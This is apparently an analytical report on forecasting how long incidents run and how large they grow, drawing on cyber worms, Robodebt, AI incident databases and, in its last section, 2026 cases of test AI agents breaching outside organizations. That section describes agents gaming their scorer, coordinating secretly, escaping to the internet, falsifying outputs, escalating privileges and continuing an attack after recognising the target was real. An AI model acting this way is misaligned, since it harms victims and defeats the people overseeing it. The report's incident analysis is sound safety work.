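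The model also stops at the first attack of the year. Halstead and Righetti did this because a first attack could lead either to better security or to imitators, and they couldn't model both. In 2017, the first attack was WannaCry, so a forecast that stopped there would have counted about $1 billion in damage and missed the $10 billion from NotPetya, which came weeks later and used the same stolen tools.

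The model was checked against the two attacks between 2009 and 2025 that cost at least $1 billion each. They imply about a 13 percent chance of such an attack each year and average damage on the order of $1 billion a year. With only two attacks, the 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from one attack in about 70 years to one in a little over two years. Even that interval is too narrow, because both attacks followed from a single leak and so aren't independent.

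### What the forecasters expected

With the Forecasting Research Institute, Halstead and Righetti also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the risk directly. The median expert gave a 41 percent chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 if AI reached the level in the scenario, about 3.5 times the chance without that level of AI. The median superforecaster gave a 15 percent chance, three times the chance without it. Under the scenario, the median expert's estimate of expected damage from all such worms in 2026 rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster's rose from $10 billion to $33 billion.

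Halstead and Righetti found the figures that assumed no AI progress implausible because they were about ten times the historical average. Part of the gap may arise because the GovAI model allows no damage above $150 billion. Both groups gave about a 0.1 percent chance to total damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in 2026, and that chance alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to expected damage. Seventeen years of data is too little to show whether such a rare outcome is possible.

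The survey had other weaknesses, which Halstead and Righetti acknowledge. Only 21 people answered in the summer of 2025 and 17 the following winter, and the second round included four experts. Halstead and Righetti chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had already commented on drafts of the study. Nobody can score most of the forecasts, because they depend on a hypothetical test result. The respondents could not discuss their answers with each other, and they disagreed widely about states such as North Korea. The median expert gave such a state a 27 percent chance of being able to develop an elite exploit within a year, and the median superforecaster gave it 70 percent.

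### Failures that don't spread by themselves

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that made many Windows computers malfunction. The outage grounded flights and cut some hospitals off from their online records. Most systems were soon working again, according to ASIS International, but the fixes were inconsistent. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike, claiming more than $500 million in losses.

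The computers that failed in the CrowdStrike outage didn't infect others, so the number affected could stop rising as soon as CrowdStrike stopped sending out the update. Losses continued for as long as computers stayed down, so the relevant duration for an outage like this is how long repairs take. A forecaster who used it as a model for a worm would leave out the spread between computers, while one who used WannaCry as a model for a bad update would wrongly include that spread.

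The survey of 93 experts gives some idea of how losses grow as an outage continues. Respondents thought a company would lose about 1 percent of its yearly revenue if its most important cloud provider went down for one day (CyberCube, 2025). Half of them expected a five-day outage to cost at least seven times as much, ASIS International reports.

A factor of seven means that days two to five each cost 1.5 times as much as the first, on average, possibly because customers leave, stocks run out and temporary workarounds fail. If losses grew in proportion to time, the factor would be five, so this is still close to steady growth. If losses follow the same curve for other durations, tripling the average length of an outage multiplies the average loss by a little under four. WannaCry, by comparison, was on course to multiply its losses by ten in four hours.

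These are opinions rather than measured losses, and the sample was weighted towards large companies and US organizations. The one-day figure of 1 percent is also surprisingly high, since one day's revenue is only about 0.27 percent of a year's. A loss that large means that the company loses nearly four days' revenue or has large costs on top of lost sales. The five-day figure may be of limited practical use because CyberCube and Munich Re say that respondents considered outages longer than 72 hours unlikely.

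### Worms that could adapt

Every copy of WannaCry checked for the same web address, so one researcher could stop nearly all of them at once. An AI-driven worm might rewrite parts of itself or change its behaviour when defenders blocked it. Responders would then have to stop each version separately. If so, forecasts based on past worms would underestimate how long an AI-driven worm could run.

Halstead and Righetti deliberately excluded worms that change their own code after release, so their GovAI study can't settle this. But a simple calculation shows how much such adaptation could matter. In their extrapolation, WannaCry would have reached every vulnerable machine about 20 hours after its release. About 6 percent of worms would last that long if containment took seven hours on average, compared with 24 percent if adaptation doubled the average to 14 hours.

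Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has made attackers much faster at an earlier step, writing code that exploits a known flaw. Halstead and Righetti describe tests by the AI company Anthropic on flaws in the Firefox browser. Its Claude Opus 4.6 model produced working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, whereas its next major cyber model, Claude Mythos, produced 181. In another test, Mythos produced attacks for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first of them 31 minutes after the patch came out. These are Anthropic's own results, obtained by expert teams with large computing budgets. Before Mythos appeared, the median expert in the GovAI survey did not expect AI to enable ordinary hackers to write elite exploits until the early 2030s, a forecast that Halstead and Righetti now call conservative.

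AI also helps defenders. In *Who Pays?*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Surnow cites Anthropic's claim that large technology companies using Mythos found previously unknown flaws five to ten times as fast as before. They found more than 10,000 within a month. Halstead and Righetti write that developers can also use such models to fix new software before releasing it, which should reduce the risk over a year or so as people replace older programs.

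However, finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the patch, and AI has done less to speed up installation. Halstead and Righetti think it takes between two weeks and three months for 90 percent of users of common software to install a patch. Surnow reports that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in attacks fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. That comparison exaggerates the change for worms, since WannaCry appeared only about two months after Microsoft's patch. But if attackers now need days and most users still need weeks, a new worm could find many more unpatched machines than WannaCry did. Attackers therefore seem to have the advantage for the first few months after a new AI capability appears.

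Defenders are better equipped to deal with a worm's ability to adapt. Security software looks for suspicious behaviour as well as known code, and a worm that rewrites itself still has to contact many machines to spread. If the worm relied on a commercial AI model, the company running the model could cut off its access. A worm that carried its own model would need powerful computers to run it, which would limit its targets.

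Conficker is a partial precedent, because Halstead and Righetti class it as a worm that changed its code after release. It was much harder to get rid of than WannaCry, as the objection predicts. It did so little damage because its owners showed restraint, so its record is no evidence about what a persistent worm would do if controlled by someone who wanted to destroy data.

Forecasters can still use past worms to estimate how quickly infections double, how many machines share a weakness and how losses spread from infected companies to their customers. But WannaCry's seven-hour run is a poor guide to how long an adaptive worm would last. Intrusions by people who changed tactics when defenders found them are a closer match, and the 2026 incidents in which AI developers' own agents broke into outside systems may be too.

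## Automated government decisions that ran for years

Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government used to reclaim welfare benefits, ran for more than four years, while WannaCry spread for seven hours before a researcher stopped most of the damage. Robodebt couldn't copy itself as WannaCry did, and the government could have switched it off at any time. The harm built up roughly as in the steady-rate model, with each debt notice adding to it, until two court cases led the government to stop.

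### How Robodebt worked

Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns in each fortnight. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment that approved the first settlement, explains that Robodebt took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in a longer period, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. She has earned $13,000, an average of $500 a fortnight over the year. If her employer gave the whole year as her period of work, the system would treat her as having hidden $500 a fortnight while on benefits. It would then bill her unless she could show otherwise, which sometimes required payslips from five years earlier.

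Robodebt used a fixed rule, not machine learning, and a clerk could have done the same sums by hand. Before the scheme, staff checked about 20,000 suspicious files a year and could ask employers for details. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, according to the overview from the Royal Commission, a public inquiry into the scheme, that the Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report* (2023).

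Robodebt's rule was so simple that anyone who knew it could see what was wrong with it. A fault inside a machine-learning model may take much longer to find, so Robodebt is a poor guide to how quickly people would notice one. It is a better guide to what happens after someone points out the fault, because that depends on officials, ministers and courts regardless of the technology.

### People affected and money claimed

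The Australian government's Robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). In 2020 the government promised to refund what people had paid and cancel the remaining claims.

A class action, in which one lawsuit covers many people, added about $112 million in compensation in 2021. Murphy then saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission later made thousands of documents public, and these supported a claim that officials had known or been recklessly indifferent. In June 2026, Beach approved a further settlement of up to $548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs. Anyone who treated the 2021 settlement as final would have missed about five-sixths of the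 eventual settlement money, even though the scheme had ended two years earlier.

The number of people affected also depends on how "affected" is defined. *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient* (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021) puts the class action's membership at about 648,000. This exceeds 433,000 partly because the class included people who had received a notice but whose debts the department calculated from income details they supplied themselves.

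The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The unlawful debts and the two settlements add up to almost exactly that amount. That figure would be a poor measure of the victims' financial losses, because more than half of the debts were never paid. The worst harm can't be measured in money. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the 2026 settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death.

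### Time to notice, admit and stop

Warnings began before the first debt notice went out:

- **Late 2014:** Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law.
- **July 2015:** The scheme began, by the courts' dating.
- **December 2016 and January 2017:** Newspapers and welfare groups reported many demonstrably wrong debts, and the department paused the online system.
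- **April 2017:** The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, concluded that the system followed the law, and it resumed.
- **August 2018:** An outside law firm's draft advice was that the department could not use averaging in this way.
- **September 2019:** The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, gave similar advice.
- **November 19, 2019:** The government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income.

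Containment time has three parts. Time to notice runs from the first harm until people who could stop it have good evidence of it. Time to admit runs from then until the responsible institution accepts that something is wrong, and time to stop runs from that acceptance until new harm ends. For Robodebt, the admission can reasonably be dated to the Solicitor-General's advice, since the government changed course soon afterwards. When noticing occurred is more debatable, so the table gives three versions.

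| Evidence that counts as noticing | Time to notice | Time to admit | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal legal advice, late 2014 | None | 50 months | 2 months |
| Public reports, by January 2017 | 18 months | 32 months | 2 months |
| Outside legal advice, August 2018 | 37 months | 13 months | 2 months |

The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent at the start of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. If that date is used, admitting the problem took longer than noticing and stopping it combined. Using August 2018 is more generous to the government, because it assumes that the Ombudsman's report had reasonably reassured officials. That assumption is weak because the National Anti-Corruption Commission found in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that a senior official had intentionally misled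 the Ombudsman during that investigation. It also found that another official had misled colleagues in 2015, and it cleared four others of corrupt conduct.

Most of the harm probably resulted from the delay in admitting the problem. By January 27, 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people through the online system. If the scheme had ended that day, roughly three-quarters of the 433,000 people eventually affected would have avoided a debt, or slightly fewer after accounting for those affected by the earlier manual version.

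Officials had a financial reason to continue Robodebt. The government expected it to provide most of the $1.7 billion that a wider package of welfare measures would save over five years. When a tribunal ruled that income averaging couldn't prove a debt, the department fixed that person's case and kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish such rulings, so other people couldn't easily rely on them. In one of the two court cases that began in 2019, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

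Containment was therefore not equally likely every month, contrary to the steady-rate model's assumption. Complaints, press coverage and tribunal rulings accumulated for years without ending the scheme, but it stopped within a year of reaching the Federal Court. A forecaster of a similar system should find out who can stop it against the operator's wishes and how long their cases usually take. Public outrage is weaker evidence that the system will stop soon.

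The January 2017 pause also shows how a list of past incidents can understate how long they lasted. A researcher compiling such a list that February might have recorded Robodebt as contained after 18 months, but it ran for almost three more years.

Repairing the harm has taken far longer than containing it. The administrators of the 2026 settlement expect to make the last payments by the end of July 2028, nearly nine years after the government stopped raising the debts.

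### What an early count misses

Nearly 100,000 people in the four and a half months after the full launch is about 22,000 a month. The table compares several estimates a forecaster could have made from early figures.

| Basis of the estimate | People with unlawful debts |
|---|---|
| Size of the last trial before the full launch | About 1,000 |
| One average month after the full launch | 22,000 |
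| Total by January 27, 2017 | 99,000 |
| That total plus three more months at the same rate | 166,000 |
| That total plus the same rate until November 2019 | 850,000 |
| Actual total | 433,000 |

A forecaster who treated the first full month as the whole incident would have been too low by a factor of about 20. The January 2017 total was too low by a factor of more than four. The trial is the worst guide, because officials then decided to expand the scheme enormously. (The trial figure counts everyone who received a notice, so the number of unlawful debts was probably even smaller.)

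Multiplying the early rate by the true duration gives about twice the actual total, because the department paused the system and then ran it more slowly. Only the three-month estimate is about as close, and it is too low by a similar margin. But the true duration depends on an end date that nobody knew in January 2017. Figures in The Canberra Times' *More than 500m raised as robodebt ramped up* imply about 13,600 debts a month in the financial year 2017–18, rising to about 21,400 a month in the nine months to March 2019. One person can have several debts, so these figures don't count people, but the pace clearly changed. The steady-rate model can give a rough size for such a scheme if the forecaster allows for officials slowing it down or speeding it up.

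A forecaster who measured the harm by money already collected would have been much further off than one who used the value of debts raised. In the second half of 2016, the program raised more than 133,000 debts worth about $300 million but had collected only $24 million, as SBS reported in *$24m of $300m Centrelink debts collected*. Collections lagged far behind because many people were repaying in small instalments. The total unlawfully claimed eventually reached about six times the early $300 million, while the total recovered reached about 31 times the early $24 million.

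### Michigan and the Netherlands

Two other scandals belong in the same class as Robodebt, mainly because in each case a public body had to reverse its own decisions before the harm could stop. Michigan's MiDAS, an automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, wrongly accused people of cheating, and Dutch authorities wrongly accused families who received childcare benefits.

The Dutch case is much harder to divide into time to notice, time to admit and time to stop. Its start is uncertain because it is unclear when the faulty algorithmic parts entered the process, as Paeth, Atherton and colleagues note in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. Its end is uncertain too. Many children went into foster care after their parents were accused, and a family can remain separated long after the last false accusation. The date of containment therefore depends on whether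 severity is counted in accusations or in years that children spent away from home.

The Dutch government resigned over the scandal, which makes it easy to remember. Like the list of major worms, a reference class of famous scandals leaves out mild cases, such as faults that an office corrected in a week, and systems whose wrong decisions nobody has noticed yet.

Three famous cases are also too few to establish an average duration, but they show that such incidents can last for years. One reason Robodebt lasted so long was that the people who could stop it would have had to admit that it was wrong, and the same could be true of other systems. An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems may go undetected for some time, but once the victim finds out, it has a strong reason to stop the agent.

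### How incident databases record long-running harm

Forecasters looking for more cases often turn to the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports. In early 2025 it held more than 750 incidents. Its definition of an incident, "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated", fits a single event such as a crash better than a scheme that sends out notices for four years.

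The editors have had to decide what to do when one system harms many people in the same way. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed calling each repeat a variant if it has the same causes, involves the same system and produces similar harm. Under that rule, each wrongful debt raised by Robodebt would be a variant of one incident. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge a tension between this approach and treating each family's harm as a separate incident.

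Whether to group a faulty system's victims into one incident or count each separately can outweigh everything else in a severity forecast. Suppose a class contains Robodebt and 99 smaller incidents that each harmed 10 people. The average is about 4,300 people per incident if Robodebt counts as one incident, but almost exactly one if each of its 433,000 victims counts as a separate incident, even though the people and the harm are the same. Grouping is the right choice for forecasting how much harm a faulty system will do before someone stops it, but the forecaster then has to check that each entry's size includes all its variants.

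Splitting a scheme by date causes a similar problem. Services Australia, the agency that now runs these payments, lists four versions of the program under different names. A database that gave each version its own entry would show four incidents lasting an average of 13 months instead of one lasting 52. Treating the Taylor Energy oil leak as a series of small spills is the same error.

Even with consistent grouping, the recorded sizes are often only minimums. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) treat the harm recorded in incident databases as a hard lower bound on the true figure. They also warn that news-based databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events and too few slow, diffuse ones. A reference class drawn from them will therefore tend to include too many finite accidents, and its average containment time will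 probably be too short.

One test was a search for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found two matching entries for 2024, each covering one case, and 12 for 2025, with an estimated total of between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 described individuals, while others drew on broad sources such as a company's statement about its users. Nearly all the estimated cases must have come from a few broad entries, so counting entries would have missed them.

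Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends can still be informative if the bias in reporting stays the same from year to year. Such trends help show whether a type of harm is becoming more common, but they do little for a severity forecast, which requires the actual size of each harm.

Severity scores have the same weakness as the reports behind them. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to rate harm in 10 categories from the reports attached to each incident. Spot checks suggested that about 20 percent of incidents might have a rating one or two points away from a human's. MIT, which hosts the resulting tracker, now says the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But even an accurate score reflects only the harm described in the available reports. A score for Robodebt based on reports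 from January 2017 would reflect about 99,000 people at most, and running the tool again would help only if someone had added later reports.

An incident scored while its harm continues is a censored case, so a forecaster should treat its recorded size as a minimum. It helps to note when the harm began, when the latest report appeared and whether that report shows that new harm had stopped. For the largest cases, a figure from a court or public inquiry is worth using in place of the database figure. These sources arrive late, but they can reveal both the final size and why containment took so long. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the rules behind automated decisions and that the government consider giving an independent body the power to audit them. Both measures could shorten the time to notice. The time to admit would shrink only if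 an auditor's findings could force an agency to act.

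## AI agents that breached outside systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of at least five outside organizations while their developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were testing the agents' hacking ability. These are the past cases most like the hypothetical agent that escapes on a Friday night and turns up on other firms' servers. Some of the breaches went unnoticed for months, yet the known losses were small. A forecaster who starts from those losses will expect little harm from the next breach, far less than one who starts from the number of agents or how long they went unnoticed.

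### The recorded breaches

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, describes three of the cases. Anthropic had begun checking its records a week earlier because OpenAI had just disclosed an attack by its own agents. Among 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found six in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor whose test environment Anthropic was using.

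In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, SecurityWeek reported. In the fifth case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets.

| Agents | Harm began | Discovered | New harm stopped | Disclosed |
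|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | January | August | | September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April or later | July 24 | | July 30 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | July 24 | Package removed after about an hour | July 30 |
| Anthropic research model | April or later | July 24 | | July 30 |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11 | By July 13 (Hugging Face), July 20 (OpenAI) | July 13 | July 16 (Hugging Face), July 21 (OpenAI) |

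| Agents | Who stopped it | Systems affected | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | | One outside system | Altered settings, exposed credentials and personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | | One company's infrastructure, in four runs | Exposed credentials and several hundred rows of data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | PyPI, a public store of software packages, removed the agent's harmful package | 15 machines, including a security company's scanner | The security company's credentials |
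| Anthropic research model | The model itself | One company's web application | |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off access | 41 data-processing workers and several server clusters | Five customer datasets, four private code repositories, many credentials |

OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports the effects of the January breach. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) gives the count of five customer datasets and compares the case with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped.

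Another case is borderline. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic doesn't mention a break-in at any particular organization.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a separate account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, and had spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records.

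OpenAI meant its agents to work alone, but in May they began leaving notes for one another on an internal server. On May 26, some of them reached the internet and created a repository on Hugging Face through someone else's account. An internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. The agents kept using the server so heavily that it failed on July 4. OpenAI then found that agents had gained administrator access. The company rebuilt the server and resumed testing on July 7. Just after midnight UTC, agents were on the internet again.

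Anyone who recorded the incident on July 6 would probably have marked it as contained, as a researcher might have marked Robodebt during its pause in January 2017. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

On the evening of July 8, an agent set up a new message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find clues there about how the scoring worked. The agents had already found answers that would have passed, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check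 how they got them.

At about 04:40 UTC on July 11, an agent obtained internal data from one of Hugging Face's servers. By about 16:00, agents were running their own commands there, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access across several clusters. In all, about 700 agents took part.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring and cut off access on July 13. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it knew that an AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On July 20, OpenAI linked the attack to its own investigation when it learned that the credentials its investigators had found were the ones stolen from Hugging Face.

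The length of the incident depends on when the count starts. Intruders were in Hugging Face's systems for about two days. OpenAI's agents had internet access for nearly 12 days, from July 8 until OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19. The incident lasted 54 days if it is counted from May 26, when agents created the repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence connecting the May activity to the attack, so the 54-day figure probably combines two incidents. They aren't wholly separate, though, because the agents that set up a message board on July 8 had been in training while the earlier board was running.

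### Whether the harm was still growing

By the time Hugging Face cut off access, the attack was well past its peak of activity. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company recovered 7,677 actions from July 11, 3,892 from July 12 and 1,130 from July 13. (Another 4,914 came from the two days before the agents got in.)

Responders didn't cause most of that decline. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that had done most to coordinate the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect an outside process shut the agents down, because none of the agents had been discussing an approaching limit. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so a forecaster shouldn't count this drop as evidence of how fast people contain such incidents.

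Recruitment had also nearly reached its limit. On July 11, the share of agents on the board that were attacking Hugging Face rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent, just over two doublings, which left few agents on the board to recruit. The growing model would overstate what came next unless it was capped at the number of agents on the board. That cap could have risen, because only a small fraction of the agents OpenAI had launched ever found the board.

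However, activity is a poor measure of harm here. The agents collected production database credentials on the afternoon of July 12 and copied private source code early on July 13, long after the coordinators had stopped. Losses kept mounting while the number of actions roughly halved from one day to the next, so a forecaster watching only traffic volume would have thought the incident was ending sooner than it was.

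The incident caused further damage at OpenAI, its source, after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Six days later, on July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's own server.

### Forecasts from losses, agents and time

The companies' disclosures don't give losses in money, so the simplest measure of severity is the number of organizations broken into. Each of the five cases counts as one, although the OpenAI agents also broke into a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI also reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. A forecaster who relies on recorded losses would expect the next breach to affect one organization, or perhaps a few.

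Other facts from the same cases support much larger numbers. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* counts seven Claude runs across Anthropic's four cases, so seven agents breached four organizations. At that rate, the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would have broken into 400 organizations if each had chosen its own targets.

For the time undetected, suppose a group of agents needs two days per organization, about as long as the OpenAI agents spent inside Hugging Face.

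| Basis of the forecast | Organizations breached |
|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | 1 |
| One every two days for nearly 12 days, until OpenAI stopped its tests | 6 |
| One every two days for seven months, as long as the January breach went unnoticed | 105 |
| 700 agents, each as successful as Anthropic's seven | 400 |

The figure of 400 is too high for a typical incident, since Anthropic's seven runs are on the list only because they succeeded, and the Hugging Face agents worked together on one target instead of spreading out. But 400 is a reasonable picture of what could happen if 700 capable agents had reasons to target different organizations.

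The figure of 105 has a different fault, which is that it counts an incident as still running until someone notices it. Anthropic found the January breach in August, but the agent had almost certainly stopped long before that, since a test run ends when the agent finishes or uses up its budget. The budget limited how long the harm could continue even though nobody was watching. An agent that could pay for its own computing wouldn't have that limit.

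The months of delay are still useful evidence of how long it can take to notice an incident. If a future agent does keep running, the people responsible for it could take anywhere from days to months to find out. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organizations in its July disclosure, and neither had noticed anything. But lone agents are harder to notice than swarms, and Hugging Face caught an attack of thousands of actions within about two days. It would be a mistake to combine the larger number of agents with the longer delay, which would give 700 × 105, or 73,500 organizations, just as it would be to multiply the Taylor Energy leak's duration by Macondo's flow.

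### Few cases with shared causes

Five small breaches are weak evidence that the next one will be small. Even if 45 percent of breaches were large, meaning they reached ten or more organizations, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing five small ones in a row. By the usual 5 percent standard, five breaches are too few to rule out any rate of large breaches below 45 percent.

That calculation assumes the five cases are independent. The same contractor built all four tests in which Claude broke into real systems, and each test environment had unintended internet access. According to Dubach, OpenAI said incidents involving Irregular were separate from its own. If the four Anthropic cases count as one, the sample is two, and the upper limit rises from 45 to 78 percent.

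Counting these incidents as only two independent cases is probably too strict. A shared cause explains why several agents got out, which matters most for frequency, but the agents behaved differently once they were out. Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. These differences give some independent information about severity. But The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* notes that each Anthropic case involved a single agent acting alone, so only one case in the sample shows how large a coordinated attack can become.

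The discoveries depend on one another too. Anthropic looked for breaches because OpenAI had disclosed one, and OpenAI made the link with help from Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, the Claude breaches might still be unknown. The time it took to notice them is therefore weak evidence of how long Anthropic would have taken by itself. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly cautioned in July that two disclosures in nine days didn't establish a pattern across the industry.

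### What the developers chose to disclose

Almost everything known about these cases comes from the companies whose agents caused them. Hugging Face's account is an exception, and the account by Wijk and colleagues is a partial exception. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, agreed with them on seven questions to answer, and had the right to remove non-public information. Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important without a note in the text, but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their drafting decisions.

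The records may be incomplete. Many of the agents aimed to hide evidence from the scorer, and about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified output. All the falsification they found was small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. There was also too much material for people to read in six days, so they had to rely on one of the two models involved in the attack to read most of it.

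These gaps probably affect minor intrusions most, because a victim would have noticed if an agent had shut down a hospital or emptied a bank. The list of epidemics is missing small outbreaks in the same way. Adding the missing cases would lower the share of breaches that are large. The losses in the known cases, however, are minimums, because stolen credentials can cause harm later and a victim that never noticed a break-in can't report its losses.

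### Switching off the agents

The agents ran on computers that the developers or their contractors controlled. Developers can stop such agents far more easily than anyone could stop WannaCry, and this may be the main reason to expect small losses from this class.

OpenAI had full control over the agents, but it still needed ten days after a monitoring alert to stop every copy. The alert flagged unusual activity at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine in OpenAI's own cloud systems. OpenAI reported that the whole family of research models was shut down by July 23, then found another copy still running and shut it down on July 29.

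The developer's control also did not help Hugging Face, which ended the intrusion on its own six days before OpenAI's alert. A smaller victim with weaker monitoring might have had to rely on OpenAI to act. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that they reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that it responded more slowly because the attack came over a weekend.

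OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but an alert alone doesn't stop the agents. The company got an alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and the staff on duty let the test continue. OpenAI is also building a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers an alert quickly. This addresses the weakness more directly, but it doesn't cover cases where staff answer the alert and let the test continue.

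Both companies had turned off safeguards that their released products include. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what its models did, and Wijk and colleagues thought OpenAI's would probably have blocked many steps in its agents' attack. Breaches by released products may therefore be rarer than these tests suggest. They would not necessarily be milder, because an agent that gets past working safeguards may be harder to stop.

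The class is least useful for forecasting incidents involving agents that no company controls. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said the attacker might be using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If that had been true, no developer could have switched the agents off, and containment would have depended on each victim and on the companies whose servers the agents were using. Containment times for human intruders or adaptive malware would be a better basis for forecasting such a case.

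### Near misses or successful containment

The five breaches can be read as near misses. At Hugging Face, the agents gained the ability to change the company's computing infrastructure, and on July 13 they altered a private code repository and proposed a change to it. The change never reached a release. Many organizations use Hugging Face software, so a harmful change could have spread to them, much as NotPetya reached companies through a Ukrainian accounting program.

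How much a near miss raises the forecast depends on how near it was. Suppose, with invented figures, that cleaning up after a breach like this costs $2 million, and that a forecaster sees a 5 percent chance that the next one will spread to users through altered software and do $1 billion of damage. The average loss is about $52 million, or 26 times the recorded loss. Nearly all of that average comes from an event that hasn't happened, so the forecaster needs to justify the 5 percent estimate.

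The case for a low figure is that such damage would not have helped the agents much. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and the company found no tampering with its public models or packages. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and some stopped pursuing Hugging Face when it turned out to hold nothing that would help. On this reading, the losses were small because the agents' goal was narrow, their budgets ran out and Hugging Face staff responded well, not because of luck like the discovery of WannaCry's kill switch.

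Yet OpenAI hadn't chosen the agents' goal of fooling the scorer, and nobody at the company foresaw that this goal would lead the agents to Hugging Face. Agents given a different task might have a reason to delete data or interrupt a service. The simultaneous shutdown on July 12 also looks like luck, unless someone can show that it would happen again.

The recorded outcomes slightly favour the containment reading. Suppose that 20 percent of breaches become large on the near-miss reading and 1 percent do on the containment reading. The chance of five small breaches in a row is then 33 percent on the near-miss reading and 95 percent on the containment reading. Before any of these cases, a forecaster who thought the two readings equally likely would have put the chance that the next breach is large at 10.5 percent. After all five, the forecaster should give the containment reading a probability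 of about 74 percent, which lowers the chance of a large breach to about 6 percent. If shared causes reduce the five cases to two independent ones, the probability of the containment reading is only about 60 percent, and the chance of a large breach is between 8 and 9 percent.

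## How surveys, markets and insurance contracts define one event

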